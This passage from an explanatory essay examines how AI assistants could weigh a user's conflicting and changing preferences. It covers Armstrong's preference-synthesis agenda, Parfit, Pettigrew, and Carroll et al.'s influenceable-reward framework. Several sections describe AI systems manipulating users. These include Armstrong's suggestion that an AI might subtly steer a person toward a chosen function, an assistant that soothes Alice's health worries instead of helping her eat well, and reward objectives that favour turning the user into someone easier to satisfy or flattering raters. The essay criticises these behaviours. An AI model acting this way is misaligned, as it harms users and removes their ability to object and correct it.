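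The proof also requires that Ruth can choose between the two ways once she has distinguished them. Discovering that she writes better when inspired would not help if she couldn't choose to be inspired. The proof covers only reflection that makes her existing commitments more precise. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, such as a year that turns a novelist into a botanist.

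The result therefore supports revising current preferences before acting on them, which is compatible with starting from them. The equation uses Ruth's present valuation as the benchmark, and the expected gain is measured by her present estimate of what she would find on reflection. The reflection principle also rules out brainwashing her to score everything higher, because she would then expect her valuations to rise. The theorem doesn't cover replacing Ruth's preferences with those of a distant idealised self, so a designer couldn't use it to justify doing that.

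Refining either the writer's or the scroller's function has a positive expected value by that function, so this doesn't help us decide which part of Ruth to start from. The scroller's function can be refined, for example, by distinguishing a feed of friends from a feed of strangers.

Another theorem in the same paper may sometimes make that decision unnecessary. London and Mohseni consider someone with two values who can't say how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Ruth might care about both finishing things and resting. Writing is better for the first, and the feed is better for the second. If she looks more closely at ways to write, she may find that dictating scenes on a slow walk with a friend gets more done than working at her desk and is more restful than the feed. She could then choose the walk without ranking the two values. The theorem shows that such a discovery has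 some positive probability if her uncertainty allows for it. But it doesn't give that probability, which could be very small, and on many evenings Ruth will still have to choose.

### The case for the neglected wants

Ruth's judgement was worth trusting because it can take her other wants into account, but a person's ideals often don't do this. In Watson's example, a man thinks his sexual desires come from the devil. He is calm and sincere, and might even be wholehearted. But if he believes this because a preacher frightened him as a boy, a system that helped him get rid of his desires would be completing what the preacher started. His desires may be better evidence of what would be good for him than his considered judgement is.

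A person's feelings can also be morally better than their principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he has the chance, he can't bring himself to do it, and thinks he is weak for it. A system that prioritized Huck's considered view of what he should do would have helped him betray Jim.

Ruth's ideal is harmless by comparison, but it may be flattering or unrealistic. She may imagine being a novelist without imagining the work of revising a fourth draft. Gloor would question whether such a person has a life goal. A system could test this by seeing what she does after a month with easy access to her draft and no phone. If she still avoids writing, that is some evidence that she likes the idea more than the work, though she could be tired.

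A system that served only Ruth's stated goal of writing a novel could make her miserable, even if the goal were real, by closing the feed at nine every night, even when she had been crying at work and wanted to look at pictures of dogs. Gloor notes that life goals can alienate people from their needs, and that people who neglect those needs for long enough may burn out and abandon the goal. Even a system that served only the novel would therefore have some reason to let Ruth rest.

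But on that reasoning, Ruth's rest matters only because it keeps her able to write. If a pill let her write every evening without burning out, the system would have no reason to give her an evening off. Most people would think she had lost something, and Watson's account explains why. He points out that people value some activities only because they have appetites for them. Eating would hardly be one of life's pleasures if nobody ever felt hungry. So a want that Ruth didn't choose can be part of what makes an evening good by her own judgement, and a system that removed the want to make room for her goal would remove that good too.

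Gloor doesn't treat life goals as the only thing that counts. He generally favours respecting them, but has doubts when a goal distresses someone who has never seriously considered the alternatives. One of his examples is a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal is to spend happy moments close to her house, a goal she may have adopted to cope with her fear. He admits he can't say exactly what makes such a goal unhealthy, but an AI system would need some way to recognise unhealthy goals.

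The best case for ranking Ruth's goals above her other wants is therefore limited. If she would feel no loss at being rid of a craving, a system has good reason to help her resist it. If she sees some value in the want, her preference for writing is a reason to give writing more of her evenings, but how many more depends on how much she values the feed, which the system can't learn from her ranking writing first.

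## Armstrong's utility function for one person at one time

A system that divides Ruth's evenings between writing and the feed needs a weight for each want and a rule for what to do when she wishes one of them weighed less. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for working out both. It builds one utility function, $U_H^t$, from the preferences a person $H$ has at or around a time $t$, including preferences about their own preferences. He gave this approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other methods.

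Armstrong starts from a broader set of preferences than Gloor's reflective goals. He includes both Ruth's liking for the feed and her wish to like it less, which then adjusts the weight given to the liking. He leaves out what an idealised Ruth would want, unless the present Ruth wishes she were more like her. He does so because he thinks people will endorse almost anything in a strange enough situation, with brain surgery as the extreme case, and he regards the conditions of coherent extrapolated volition as very strange.

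### From passing thoughts to full preferences

Armstrong builds the utility function from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference belongs to a person's mental model of a situation. It compares two versions of the situation that differ in one respect, and its weight is how strongly the person feels it. For example, Ruth pictures her desk with a finished chapter on it, then without one, and prefers the first. She doesn't consider whether finishing the chapter lost her a friend, because her mental model doesn't include her friends.

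Armstrong knew from his own impossibility result that behaviour would not determine what Ruth prefers, so he chose to count these mental comparisons as her preferences. Nothing forces this choice, and he calls it a normative assumption. The assumption gets around the impossibility result because the comparisons are part of how her brain works, not what she does. It also means that two people who would behave identically in every situation could have different preferences.

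A system then has to work out what the models in Ruth's head are about, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. For example, it has to identify which pattern in her neurons stands for "chapter". Armstrong would say that a pattern stands for chapters if knowing its state helps to predict facts about chapters. He warns that a clever enough search could find a contrived pattern that fits by accident.

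Concepts also come with associations, which can help a system when the concept itself stops applying. People who want "natural" products often mean healthy, traditional and unpolluting ones, and a system could still look for those qualities on a space station, where "natural" no longer clearly applies. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong imagines a robot that sorts blue eggs from red cubes and encounters a purple icosahedron. The colour is halfway between the two, so the robot uses its next strongest association, sharp edges, and treats the object as a cube. Another robot with different associations might treat it as an egg, and neither would be making a mistake.

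Next, the system groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to every possible situation. For example, a fear of being mugged in a particular alley becomes an aversion to violence and theft anywhere. Without this step, a utility function could match every comparison Ruth has ever made but be useless in a new situation. Armstrong thought standard machine learning should be able to do this.

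Wei Dai didn't see how an algorithm could extend some of his preferences. He values positive conscious experience, but he couldn't say whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having any, and the algorithm would have to answer that question. People try to settle what they mean by such ideas by doing philosophy, so Dai suggested finding out what doing philosophy involves and then perhaps teaching it to an AI. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged to the earlier step of symbol grounding, and agreed that machine learning wasn't yet up to the task "at all". Treating the problem as part of symbol grounding doesn't make it any easier. For example, Ruth wants to write, but she has never decided whether it counts as writing if the system drafts a scene and she rewrites half of it.

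Armstrong thinks the hardest part is that human values are underdefined. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that values are also contradictory, changeable and manipulable, but that these problems are relatively easy to deal with. His example of underdefined values is a country whose elected leader starts behaving like a dictator. Citizens believe in resisting tyranny and in putting up with bad election results, and this case has features of both. They have no preference about it yet because they have never considered it. He concludes that people should avoid futures in which their moral categories break down, however much else changes.

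### One-step questions

A person has few of their preferences in mind at any moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong observes that while he is explaining an idea, he isn't thinking about his political beliefs or his taste in music, though he could say what they are if somebody asked. A system therefore has to ask the person about their preferences, or predict what they would answer.

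However, experiments on wording suggest that a question can create the preference it was supposed to find. Armstrong's earlier post, *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will oppose it if the first description they hear begins with lazy people cheating, but favour it if that description begins with efficient people optimising. In that post he wanted to average over the ways the person might form a view without undue influence from the AI.

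The 2019 agenda has a stricter rule, which counts preferences as basic only if they appear in answer to one-step hypotheticals. These are questions short enough to leave the person in roughly their ordinary state of mind. The rule allows "Imagine that you and your family live in space", but not a long story about life in space with a villain. Armstrong (2019) writes in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* that a real questioner could ask one or perhaps two questions about a subject before the person's attitude changed and spoiled any further data.

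Armstrong accepts a conditional preference only if a short experience could meet its condition. Many people would agree that if they heard a convincing argument for something, they would want to want it. They have that preference now, so without this limit, every long argument would count again. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell, even when the person feels certain, because their ordinary concepts may not work there.

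A reader of the post on one-step hypotheticals asked whether the original answer, rather than the later ones, might be the spoiled data. This is a fair question for anyone who wants to start from reflective preferences. Ruth may say she wouldn't like an evening class because she is tired, but by the fifth question have a view that she would stand by next week. Armstrong's rule protects her from being led by the questions, but it also favours first thoughts. A meta-preference that her considered views should count for more would partly correct this, but only on matters she has already considered.

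### Why one moment, and why a utility function

The utility function is defined for a single time $t$, so it doesn't have to represent changes in preferences. If Ruth wants a promotion in March and a novel in October, her function for October doesn't have to reconcile the two. What she says in March can still be evidence about her preferences in October, provided the system has a good theory of how they change.

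Fixing the time at $t$ also limits manipulation, because nothing the system does to Ruth after $t$ changes what it is supposed to learn. The system could still rig the answer through its choice of questions, so Armstrong also relies on the one-step rule and on separate work on removing a learner's incentive to influence what it learns.

"At or around" a moment doesn't specify how long a period to sample, and the length affects the result. A system that samples Ruth only at half past nine in the evening will find that she badly wants the feed. Armstrong calls this overfitting to momentary urges and considers averaging over a longer period, but a longer period allows her preferences to drift more and gives a manipulative system more time to influence her. The time version of the arbitrariness objection therefore also applies, on a smaller scale, to the choice between an hour, a week and a year.

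Human preferences are nothing like a utility function, but Armstrong wants to construct one from them, mainly for stability. Suppose Ruth would pay a little to swap the feed for writing, writing for a film, and the film for the feed. She could pay three times and end up where she began. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the pressure to avoid pointless losses pushes any set of preferences towards a utility function, and that this pressure will grow as people gain control over their own minds. He would rather begin with a reasonable synthesis that is already stable than let people's preferences change until they settle into a form nobody chose. A utility function is also easier to apply to new situations.

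Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premise that people or AI systems ought to maximise expected utility. Ruth can avoid paying three times by refusing to trade in circles, without deciding how much rest a finished chapter is worth. So the pressure Armstrong describes gives her a reason to be consistent, but it may not require her to measure everything she cares about on one scale.

Dai objected that the scheme would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to do philosophy well. Armstrong acknowledges that it is hard to leave room for moral growth in a function that doesn't change. He thinks adding a slider that made people gradually less selfish would be a cheat, because everyone would know in advance where it ended.

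### Weighting the preferences

To combine the generalised preferences, Armstrong's default method is to add them up according to their weights:

$$U_H = \sum_i w_i\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ scores outcomes by one preference and $w_i$ is its weight. Armstrong doesn't expect contradictions between preferences to cause much trouble, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites and maximizing a weighted sum leads to a compromise. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent computer games.

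Before adding the preferences together, the designer has to put them on a common scale. In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong tends to scale each $u_i$ by the gap between the highest and lowest $u_i$ the person could achieve. A commenter objected that this gap depends on the person's abilities, so two people who wanted the same things would end up with different values if one were more capable. Armstrong answered that the method is supposed to measure how much difference the person makes to each preference by working for it rather than against it.

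The gap also depends on the date. If a writing competition closes tomorrow, Ruth can do a lot today to improve her chance of winning and almost nothing in two days' time, so her wish to win gets a different scale depending on when the designer measures it. Armstrong accepts this and would set the scales only once, at a particular time. The commenter thought people would almost certainly regret doing so, and took that as a sign that something was wrong with the idea. Armstrong thought any method that compares expected futures would have this problem.

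A sum is a poor way to combine some preferences. Ruth wants there to be a good novel about her home town, but she also wants to be the one who writes it. If the system wrote three such novels for her, their contribution to the sum might make up for her unmet wish to write one herself. For preferences about who one is, Armstrong would consider a smooth version of the minimum, which gives the most weight to the least satisfied preference.

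### Weights on the weights

Armstrong next adds meta-preferences, arranged in levels so that each may refer only to preferences on lower levels. This excludes most of the loops that arise when a preference applies to itself, as in "all simple meta-preferences should count for less". The system combines the meta-preferences, uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them, and then recalculates the sum. Like Franklin and colleagues, Armstrong doesn't let a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong want.

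For example, the sorting robot has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which removes its preferences about objects left on the conveyor belt because they have lower weights. It also has a meta-preference for treating eggs and cubes alike, which moves the two sets of weights closer together but isn't strong enough to make them equal.

In a simpler example with invented numbers, Ruth wants dessert (weight 3) and wants to be healthy (weight 2). She also wishes she cared less about sweets. The designer's default rule turns that wish into a multiplier for the weight of dessert.

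| Default rule | Weight of dessert | Weight of health | Stronger want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the wish | 3 | 2 | Dessert |
| Multiply by 0.8 | 2.4 | 2 | Dessert |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Health |

Health outweighs dessert whenever the multiplier is below two thirds. Ruth said she wanted to care less, but not how much less, so if she has to choose between dessert every evening and none at all, the designer's default determines which she gets. The designer could ask her for a number, but a commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* pointed out that people find it hard to use a scale consistently, particularly over several orders of magnitude, and may not realize this.

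Ruth may also have opinions about the procedure, such as that wishes about wishes should count double. Armstrong includes a special class of meta-preferences about the synthesis itself. The standard method has to combine these before they can change anything, even if Ruth rejects that method, so it limits how far she can overrule it. Armstrong notes in *Full toy model for preference learning* that the result depends critically on how much weight the standard method has at the start.

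In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no appeal to meta-preferences can avoid this. Watson found a regress in desires about desires, and Spizzirri describes a version of it for conflicts between values. If a designer settles such a conflict by asking how people want it settled, the answers are values too, and they conflict in the same way. The designer can ask how people want that new conflict settled, but must either stop at an arbitrary level or never finish.

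Armstrong acknowledges that his method is based on a small number of arbitrary choices. In an earlier sketch of it, he compares himself to someone who starts designing a Formula One car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and lets an AI finish the job. He expects the AI to change a great deal, but hopes to have set it on the right path. Spizzirri's argument therefore describes Armstrong's method accurately but does not refute it. The remaining dispute is over how much harm the arbitrary choices do.

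Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. He concludes that no set of weights is correct, and that a system that acts on one suppresses a real conflict. He also thinks that a specification becomes dangerous once it stops responding to the people and events it governs, and a function fixed at $t$ is a clear example. Replacing it every year would not satisfy him, because each replacement would be just as fixed until the next. He would prefer a system whose values keep developing as it interacts with the world, although he leaves open whether anyone can build one.

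### Adequate rather than elegant

Armstrong responds to complaints about arbitrary choices by arguing that most of these choices shouldn't matter. In *Resolving human values completely and adequately* he blames the lack of progress on people trying to do the job too well. They either produce a complete theory that ignores most of what people care about, such as the view that only pleasure counts, or analyse a tiny part of the problem thoroughly, as in the many papers on the trolley problem. He aims for something complete and adequate, and accepts that it will be ugly. He hopes the many possible ways of doing the synthesis will all lead to a utility function that avoids disaster.

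Ruth's desserts can show why he might be right. She doesn't really have to choose between dessert every evening and none, and the first dessert of the week probably pleases her more than the sixth. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview from 2022, he suggested that one cautious way to combine conflicting values is to add their logarithms, which builds in diminishing returns of this kind. If $x$ is the share of evenings with dessert, and $d$ and $h$ are the weights of dessert and health, the system maximises

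$$d \log x + h \log (1-x), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{d}{d+h}$$

Ruth has dessert three evenings a week with weights of 1.5 and 2, and nearly four with weights of 2.4 and 2. The default that reversed the outcome in the table now changes her week by less than one dessert, and it would be odd to call either result a failure.

Armstrong expects this to hold for most conflicts, especially in a future with vastly more resources, where a system could satisfy even a weak preference with a small share of them. He recognises that it won't hold when two preferences are direct opposites. It also won't hold when the options are indivisible. Ruth can't take three sevenths of a place on a botany course, and she has only one evening a day however wealthy she is.

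He also keeps weak preferences in the sum, because he thinks most AI catastrophes would come from utility functions that are too simple. A commenter on *Synthesising divergent preferences* imagined a function with a thousand weak preferences, one of which mistakenly has an enormous maximum instead of a small one, and the system can reach that maximum by making paperclips. That one error would make the whole sum unsafe. Armstrong agreed, said that a soft minimum would do better than a sum, and called including every preference necessary but not sufficient.

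Armstrong's best evidence that the free choices matter is an example in the same post. It concerns someone who has never thought hard about how many people there should be, but who vaguely likes the idea of maximising total happiness, cares about equality, and remembers plenty of good and bad societies from history and fiction. The system predicts that this person would accept the mere addition argument, on which it is no worse to add people whose lives are worth living to a happy population. It also predicts that they would recoil from the repugnant conclusion, which is that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and very happy one.

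Armstrong gives total happiness some extra weight because the first argument sounds persuasive. He concedes that he picked these arguments because philosophers discuss them, and that the result depends on whether the designer fixes the person's preferences before or after they hear an argument. All of this happens at a single moment $t$, inside a prediction, so fixing the moment doesn't answer the path version of the arbitrariness objection, because the designer still chooses which arguments the person hears and in what order.

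Adequacy also doesn't help with a person whose values are bad. Armstrong's procedure removes preferences that rest on false beliefs. If Ruth wants to date a man because she thinks he would make her happy, but he wouldn't, the system keeps her wish to be happy and steers her away from him. But Armstrong says that if the person is evil, the function will be evil too. He leaves protecting everyone else to a later stage, when somebody combines different people's functions and might remove the preferences for harming others.

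What counts as adequate also depends on who is judging. Dai asked what the system would do for the philosopher William MacAskill, who might want to find out his values by doing philosophy. Armstrong predicted that MacAskill would see why somebody had built the result but would say it didn't fit together as he would like, and this was what Armstrong meant by adequate. Dai worried that if there are moral truths, a result that satisfies most people's present standards could still be terrible. Armstrong finds moral realism less coherent the more he works on the subject, but said he would defer to anyone with a specific theory and compelling reasons for it.

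### Nothing to check the answer against

Charlie Steiner sympathised with the project and preferred it to most proposals for value learning. Steiner (2019), in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, compared it to the early history of image recognition. People spent years designing by hand the features a program should look for, but much larger models with almost no hand-designed parts later did better. Armstrong's scheme has many hand-designed parts, and Steiner suspected that the first of them concealed most of the difficulty. To extract a partial preference and the mental model behind it, an AI would already need to understand people in roughly the terms they use for themselves.

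A system trained only to predict people would tend to use other terms. In Steiner's example, a system might describe a person's wish to stay healthy as a wish to keep her organs in their present state. For now, both descriptions imply the same choices. With better technology they could imply different ones, since a person who wants to be healthy might be happy to replace half her body with machinery.

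Steiner also distrusted the upper levels. People often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if a system carried them out, and he trusted the result less with each extra step. Ruth might announce after a bad week that only her work should count. She would mean it, and a system that took it as a meta-preference with a high weight could remove her friends from the sum. When Dai raised the similar worry that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences. That would protect Ruth's friends, but someone has to recognise when a person's meta-preferences are terrible, and Ruth can't do that for herself if her judgement is in doubt.

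Steiner also wrote, in a comment on the agenda, that $U_H$ exists in the AI's model of the person rather than inside the person. In his view, once a designer has chosen the model and the procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to compare its answer with. He found this liberating, because the task becomes modelling people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed, and said it was one reason he speaks of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

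If they are right, no designer has picked the wrong starting point in the sense of missing preferences that were really there, but a designer who multiplies by 0.8 also can't claim to have found what Ruth wants. When a commenter asked about people's true values, Armstrong said he was entirely convinced that they don't exist. Different assumptions give different values, and we have no principled way to choose among the assumptions except using our own contradictory and underdefined meta-preferences.

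So it matters what happens when Ruth sees her function and says it is wrong. Armstrong expects nearly everyone to do this, because people dislike being told what they really want. He suggested involving people in constructing their functions so that they would accept them more readily. He also suggested that if the AI's designers were confident that a function was safe, the AI might subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't simply let people change the function and learn from the results, and pointed out that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less.

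The commenter has the stronger argument. Some refusals are just contrariness, but Ruth might also refuse because the system misinterpreted an answer about evening classes that she gave when she was tired. If there are no actual preferences to check the synthesis against, her refusal is one of the few signs that it has gone wrong, and a system that steered her out of objecting would remove that sign.

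### After 2019

Armstrong published the robot example later in 2019. In November of that year he also published a much shorter version of the agenda, which put more emphasis on giving an AI people's instinctive understanding of one another's minds. By 2022 he had moved to the company Aligned AI, where he worked on what he called concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations that nobody had in mind when they formed it. He had found this the hardest part of the agenda.

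In one of Armstrong's test problems, a system learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". It is then given smiling faces marked "sad". The system has to detect that two features that always appeared together no longer do, and list the things it might have been meant to learn. He told AXRP that getting the right candidate onto the list is a bigger challenge than choosing from it. He was optimistic partly because people have extended ideas to new cases before, as when the statement that all men are created equal eventually led to votes for women.

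His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pressed him on how to choose between preferences that fit the same evidence. In Filan's example, someone who has always wanted a higher bank balance might want it to keep rising, or might want it to fall from next Tuesday. Averaging the two gives a person who doesn't care either way. Armstrong replied that nothing else in human values reverses for no reason, and that people would reject the second interpretation if asked. He added that their answer counts as evidence only under some assumptions about how what people say relates to what they value.

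He also thought that programmers make such assumptions without noticing. Someone who writes a clickbait filter may tell it to be suspicious of articles written as lists. Clickbait is by definition something that attracts people's attention but isn't good for them, so this rule contains a judgement about readers' interests even though it looks like a technical detail. Armstrong didn't regard this as a flaw. If he found a formula that ruled out a common way for AI systems to cheat, he would write it into the procedure himself, and he considered that no worse than having the system infer the same thing from people's preferences.

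## An assistant whose user's preferences will change

Armstrong dealt with changing preferences by defining a person's utility function for a single time $t$, but people may use the same assistant for years. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant targets the preferences it has currently inferred, which makes no allowance for changes in the user or society.

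Suppose that in October Ruth tells her assistant to keep the feed closed after nine, even if she later asks for it back. In March she asks for it back. She is rested and calm, has made friends on the feed, and now thinks the rule was silly. The assistant has to disobey either her October instruction or her March request. According to the time version of the arbitrariness objection, it has no better reason to follow her preferences from one date than from the other.

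### Parfit on "I" and "now"

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit examined a similar question about what a person has most reason to do. On the self-interest theory, Ruth has most reason to do whatever will make her whole life go best for her, and her life at sixty counts as much as her life tonight. On the present-aim theory, she has most reason to do what will best fulfil the desires she has now. Impartial benevolence gives equal weight to everyone's happiness, whenever they have it.

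| Theory | May Ruth favour herself over other people? | May she favour what she wants now over what she will want later? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

Parfit argues that the self-interest theory is a hybrid, because it lets reasons depend on the person but not on the time, and that its opponents can therefore attack it from both sides. Suppose someone asks why Ruth shouldn't give up her evening for a stranger who would gain more from it. A self-interest theorist can answer that Ruth is deciding what *she* should do, so she may decide from her own point of view. But a present-aim theorist can add that Ruth is deciding what to do *now*, so she may decide from her present point of view. If the self-interest theorist replies that a reason can't depend on the date, a defender of impartial benevolence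 can say that a reason can't depend on the person either.

Parfit concludes that a theory should treat "I" and "now" alike, which the self-interest theory does not. A present-aim theorist also has to say whether reasons depend on place. Parfit answers that nobody needs to add "here", because a person can't be in two places at once.

The philosopher Robert Adams (1989) didn't think self-interest theorists needed a special argument for treating people and times differently. Parfit himself gives pain a rational importance that he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he thinks this is obvious and offers no argument for it either. Adams's reply is fair, but it leaves the dispute to intuition, and people's intuitions about their future selves differ.

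The present-aim theory doesn't tell people to live for the moment. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for good in a minute. Pressing a button would stop it at once but then bring it back for fifty years. Only someone who cared about nothing but their present state of mind would press it. On the version Parfit defends, reason may require Ruth to care equally about every part of her life, but she can still care more about writing a masterpiece. He thinks that desire is no less rational than concern for her own interests.

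Parfit's present-aim theory is about people's reasons for action, so a designer who applies it to an assistant has to be careful about what "now" refers to. In October, the theory supports what Ruth wants in October, and in March it supports what she wants in March. An assistant that still maximises the October function in March serves neither her present aims nor her life as a whole. The theory would therefore support an assistant that starts from Ruth's current preferences and keeps updating as they change, but not one that fixes $t$ for good.

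### Giving every self a weight

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, thinks that a person's past, present and future selves should all have a say in the person's decisions. He treats the person as a collective of these selves, with the present self making decisions for the collective until the next self takes over. He explains the idea in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), which draws on a book he wrote.

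Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives a rule for these decisions. If $u_i(o)$ is the value that self $i$ gives to a whole life $o$, and $w_i$ is the weight that the present self gives to self $i$, then the value to use in deciding is

$$G(o) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(o)$$

with weights that add up to 1. In one of his examples, a man values a child-free life at 12 and a parent's life at 8. If he adopts, he will value the parent's life at 128 and the child-free life at 4. Suppose he gives three quarters of the weight to his present self. Adopting then scores $\tfrac34 \times 8 + \tfrac14 \times 128 = 38$. Staying child-free scores 12, because he will go on valuing that life at 12 if he chooses it. He should therefore adopt, although he would currently rather not.

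Another man prefers becoming a parent to staying child-free, by 128 to 120. As a parent he would still prefer it, but the scores would be only 12 to 8, because his whole life would seem worse to him. With the same weights, adopting scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120. He wants to adopt and would be glad afterwards that he had, yet Pettigrew thinks he has good reason not to. If we asked each self only which life it preferred, we would miss how much it values each one.

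Pettigrew offers some principles for setting the weights. Since the present self decides for the whole person, it should normally give every other self some weight. It may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for it, or to a future self who will have to live with the decision. It may ignore a self whose values it finds morally abhorrent. It may, but need not, give less weight to a future self it hardly recognises. Pettigrew accepts that these principles allow many different weightings.

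Sometimes the exact weights don't matter. The first man should adopt unless he gives more than about 97% of the weight to his present self, though that result depends heavily on the 128 and on the assumption that a parent's 128 and a child-free man's 12 are on the same scale. In other cases the weights will decide the choice, and the person may never have set any. Pettigrew suggests looking for evidence of them in what people say and choose, such as how much they save for retirement. But if Ruth has never thought about how much she owes to herself at sixty, an assistant that infers a weight from her pension may be attributing to her an opinion she doesn't have.

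The weights can also change. In October, Ruth might give most of the weight to her October self, and in March she might give most of it to her March self. Pettigrew replies that when we choose on behalf of other people, we have to give them some weight, but we don't have to use the weights they would choose. That seems right for Ruth, because someone has to decide in October and only the October Ruth can. But an assistant will still be there in March, so it can let the October Ruth set the weights for October's decisions and then ask her again, except where a decision in October can't be undone.

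### Preferences that the assistant can change

Asking the user again is safe only if the assistant hasn't steered the answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. It learned to soothe her worries about her health because this works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this when she made the request.

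Engineers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states of the world, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single function with a family of functions, $R_\theta$. The label $\theta$ stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. An action $a_t$ can now change both the world $s$ and the person:

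$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Different versions of the person can score the same day differently. If one way of acting is best by every version's scores, the assistant can follow it. Otherwise, the problem is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which version's scores count.

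Over a period of $H$ days, three possible answers are

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Under initial reward, the person scores every day with the preferences she had at the start. Developers do roughly this when they learn someone's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them. Under real-time reward, she scores each day with the preferences she has that day. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time does something similar, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under final reward, she scores every day with the preferences she has at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training a chatbot on human ratings, because the raters judge an answer after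 reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

### Ten days of writing or gaming

Suppose Ruth's assistant can either leave her alone, in which case she writes every day for ten days, or introduce her to an online game that changes what she cares about. Ruth is currently self A, who values a day of writing at 5 and a day of gaming at 0. If the assistant introduces the game, she becomes self B, who values a day of writing at 2 and a day of gaming at 8, and she plays every day instead. To keep the sums simple, assume she changes before the first day and doesn't change back.

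Under initial reward, self A scores both lives, giving writing 50 and gaming 0, so the assistant leaves Ruth alone. Under real-time or final reward, self A gives the writing life a total of 50 and self B gives the gaming life a total of 80, so the assistant turns her into a gamer.

Each self endorses the life that produced it. Self A prefers the writing life by 50 to 0, and self B prefers the gaming life by 80 to 20. If a researcher asked Ruth on the tenth day whether she was happy with what the assistant had done, she would say yes in either case.

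The comparison of 50 with 80 also assumes that the two selves use the same scale. If we halved all of self B's scores, she would make the same choices, but her ten days of gaming would be worth 40, and the assistant would leave Ruth alone. We could instead scale each self's scores so that the life she prefers gets 1 and the other gets 0. Both lives would then score 1 under real-time reward, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer either. Nothing Ruth does as a writer or gamer would show which scale is right.

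Pettigrew's rule also needs a common scale. If we accept the scores and give self A a weight of $w$, the gaming life is worth $80(1-w)$, because self A scores it at zero. It beats the writing life only if $w$ is below three eighths. With $w$ at three quarters, as in Pettigrew's examples, the gaming life is worth 20, so the assistant leaves Ruth alone.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an assistant that can change its user.

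| Notion | Whose scores count | What happens to Ruth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | She stays a writer | It can lock in her early preferences |
| Real-time reward | Hers on each day | She becomes a gamer | It rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, for every day | She becomes a gamer | Her earlier selves have no say |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had on each day without the assistant | She stays a writer, if she would have anyway | It can't reward improving on the way she would have changed |
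| Constrained real-time reward | Hers on each day, but the assistant may not alter how her preferences develop | She stays a writer | It may leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Hers today, ignoring later days | It depends which self scores the first day | It makes the assistant less capable and still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | It depends whether the designer picks A or B | Somebody has to pick |
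| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become | She stays a writer | It often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the objectives that still allow influence. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every self the person could become scores the assistant's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the options that pass this test, the assistant chooses one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. It could fix Ruth's printer, since neither the writer nor the gamer would mind, but it couldn't introduce her to the game, because self A would lose 50 points.

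An assistant that plans only a short way ahead may still influence its user in unwanted ways. Suppose self A scores the day on which Ruth changes, and gives it 0. After two days the gaming life has 8 points and the writing life has 10, so an assistant planning for two days leaves her alone. After three days the totals are 16 and 15, so an assistant planning for three days changes her. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible selves, where the change is permanent. If the second self's long-run average score is higher than the first's could be, an assistant maximising real-time reward will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

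But a system that plans only for today will keep recommending clickbait because it gets clicks, even though it makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards. A system that plans further ahead can take that loss of trust into account. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

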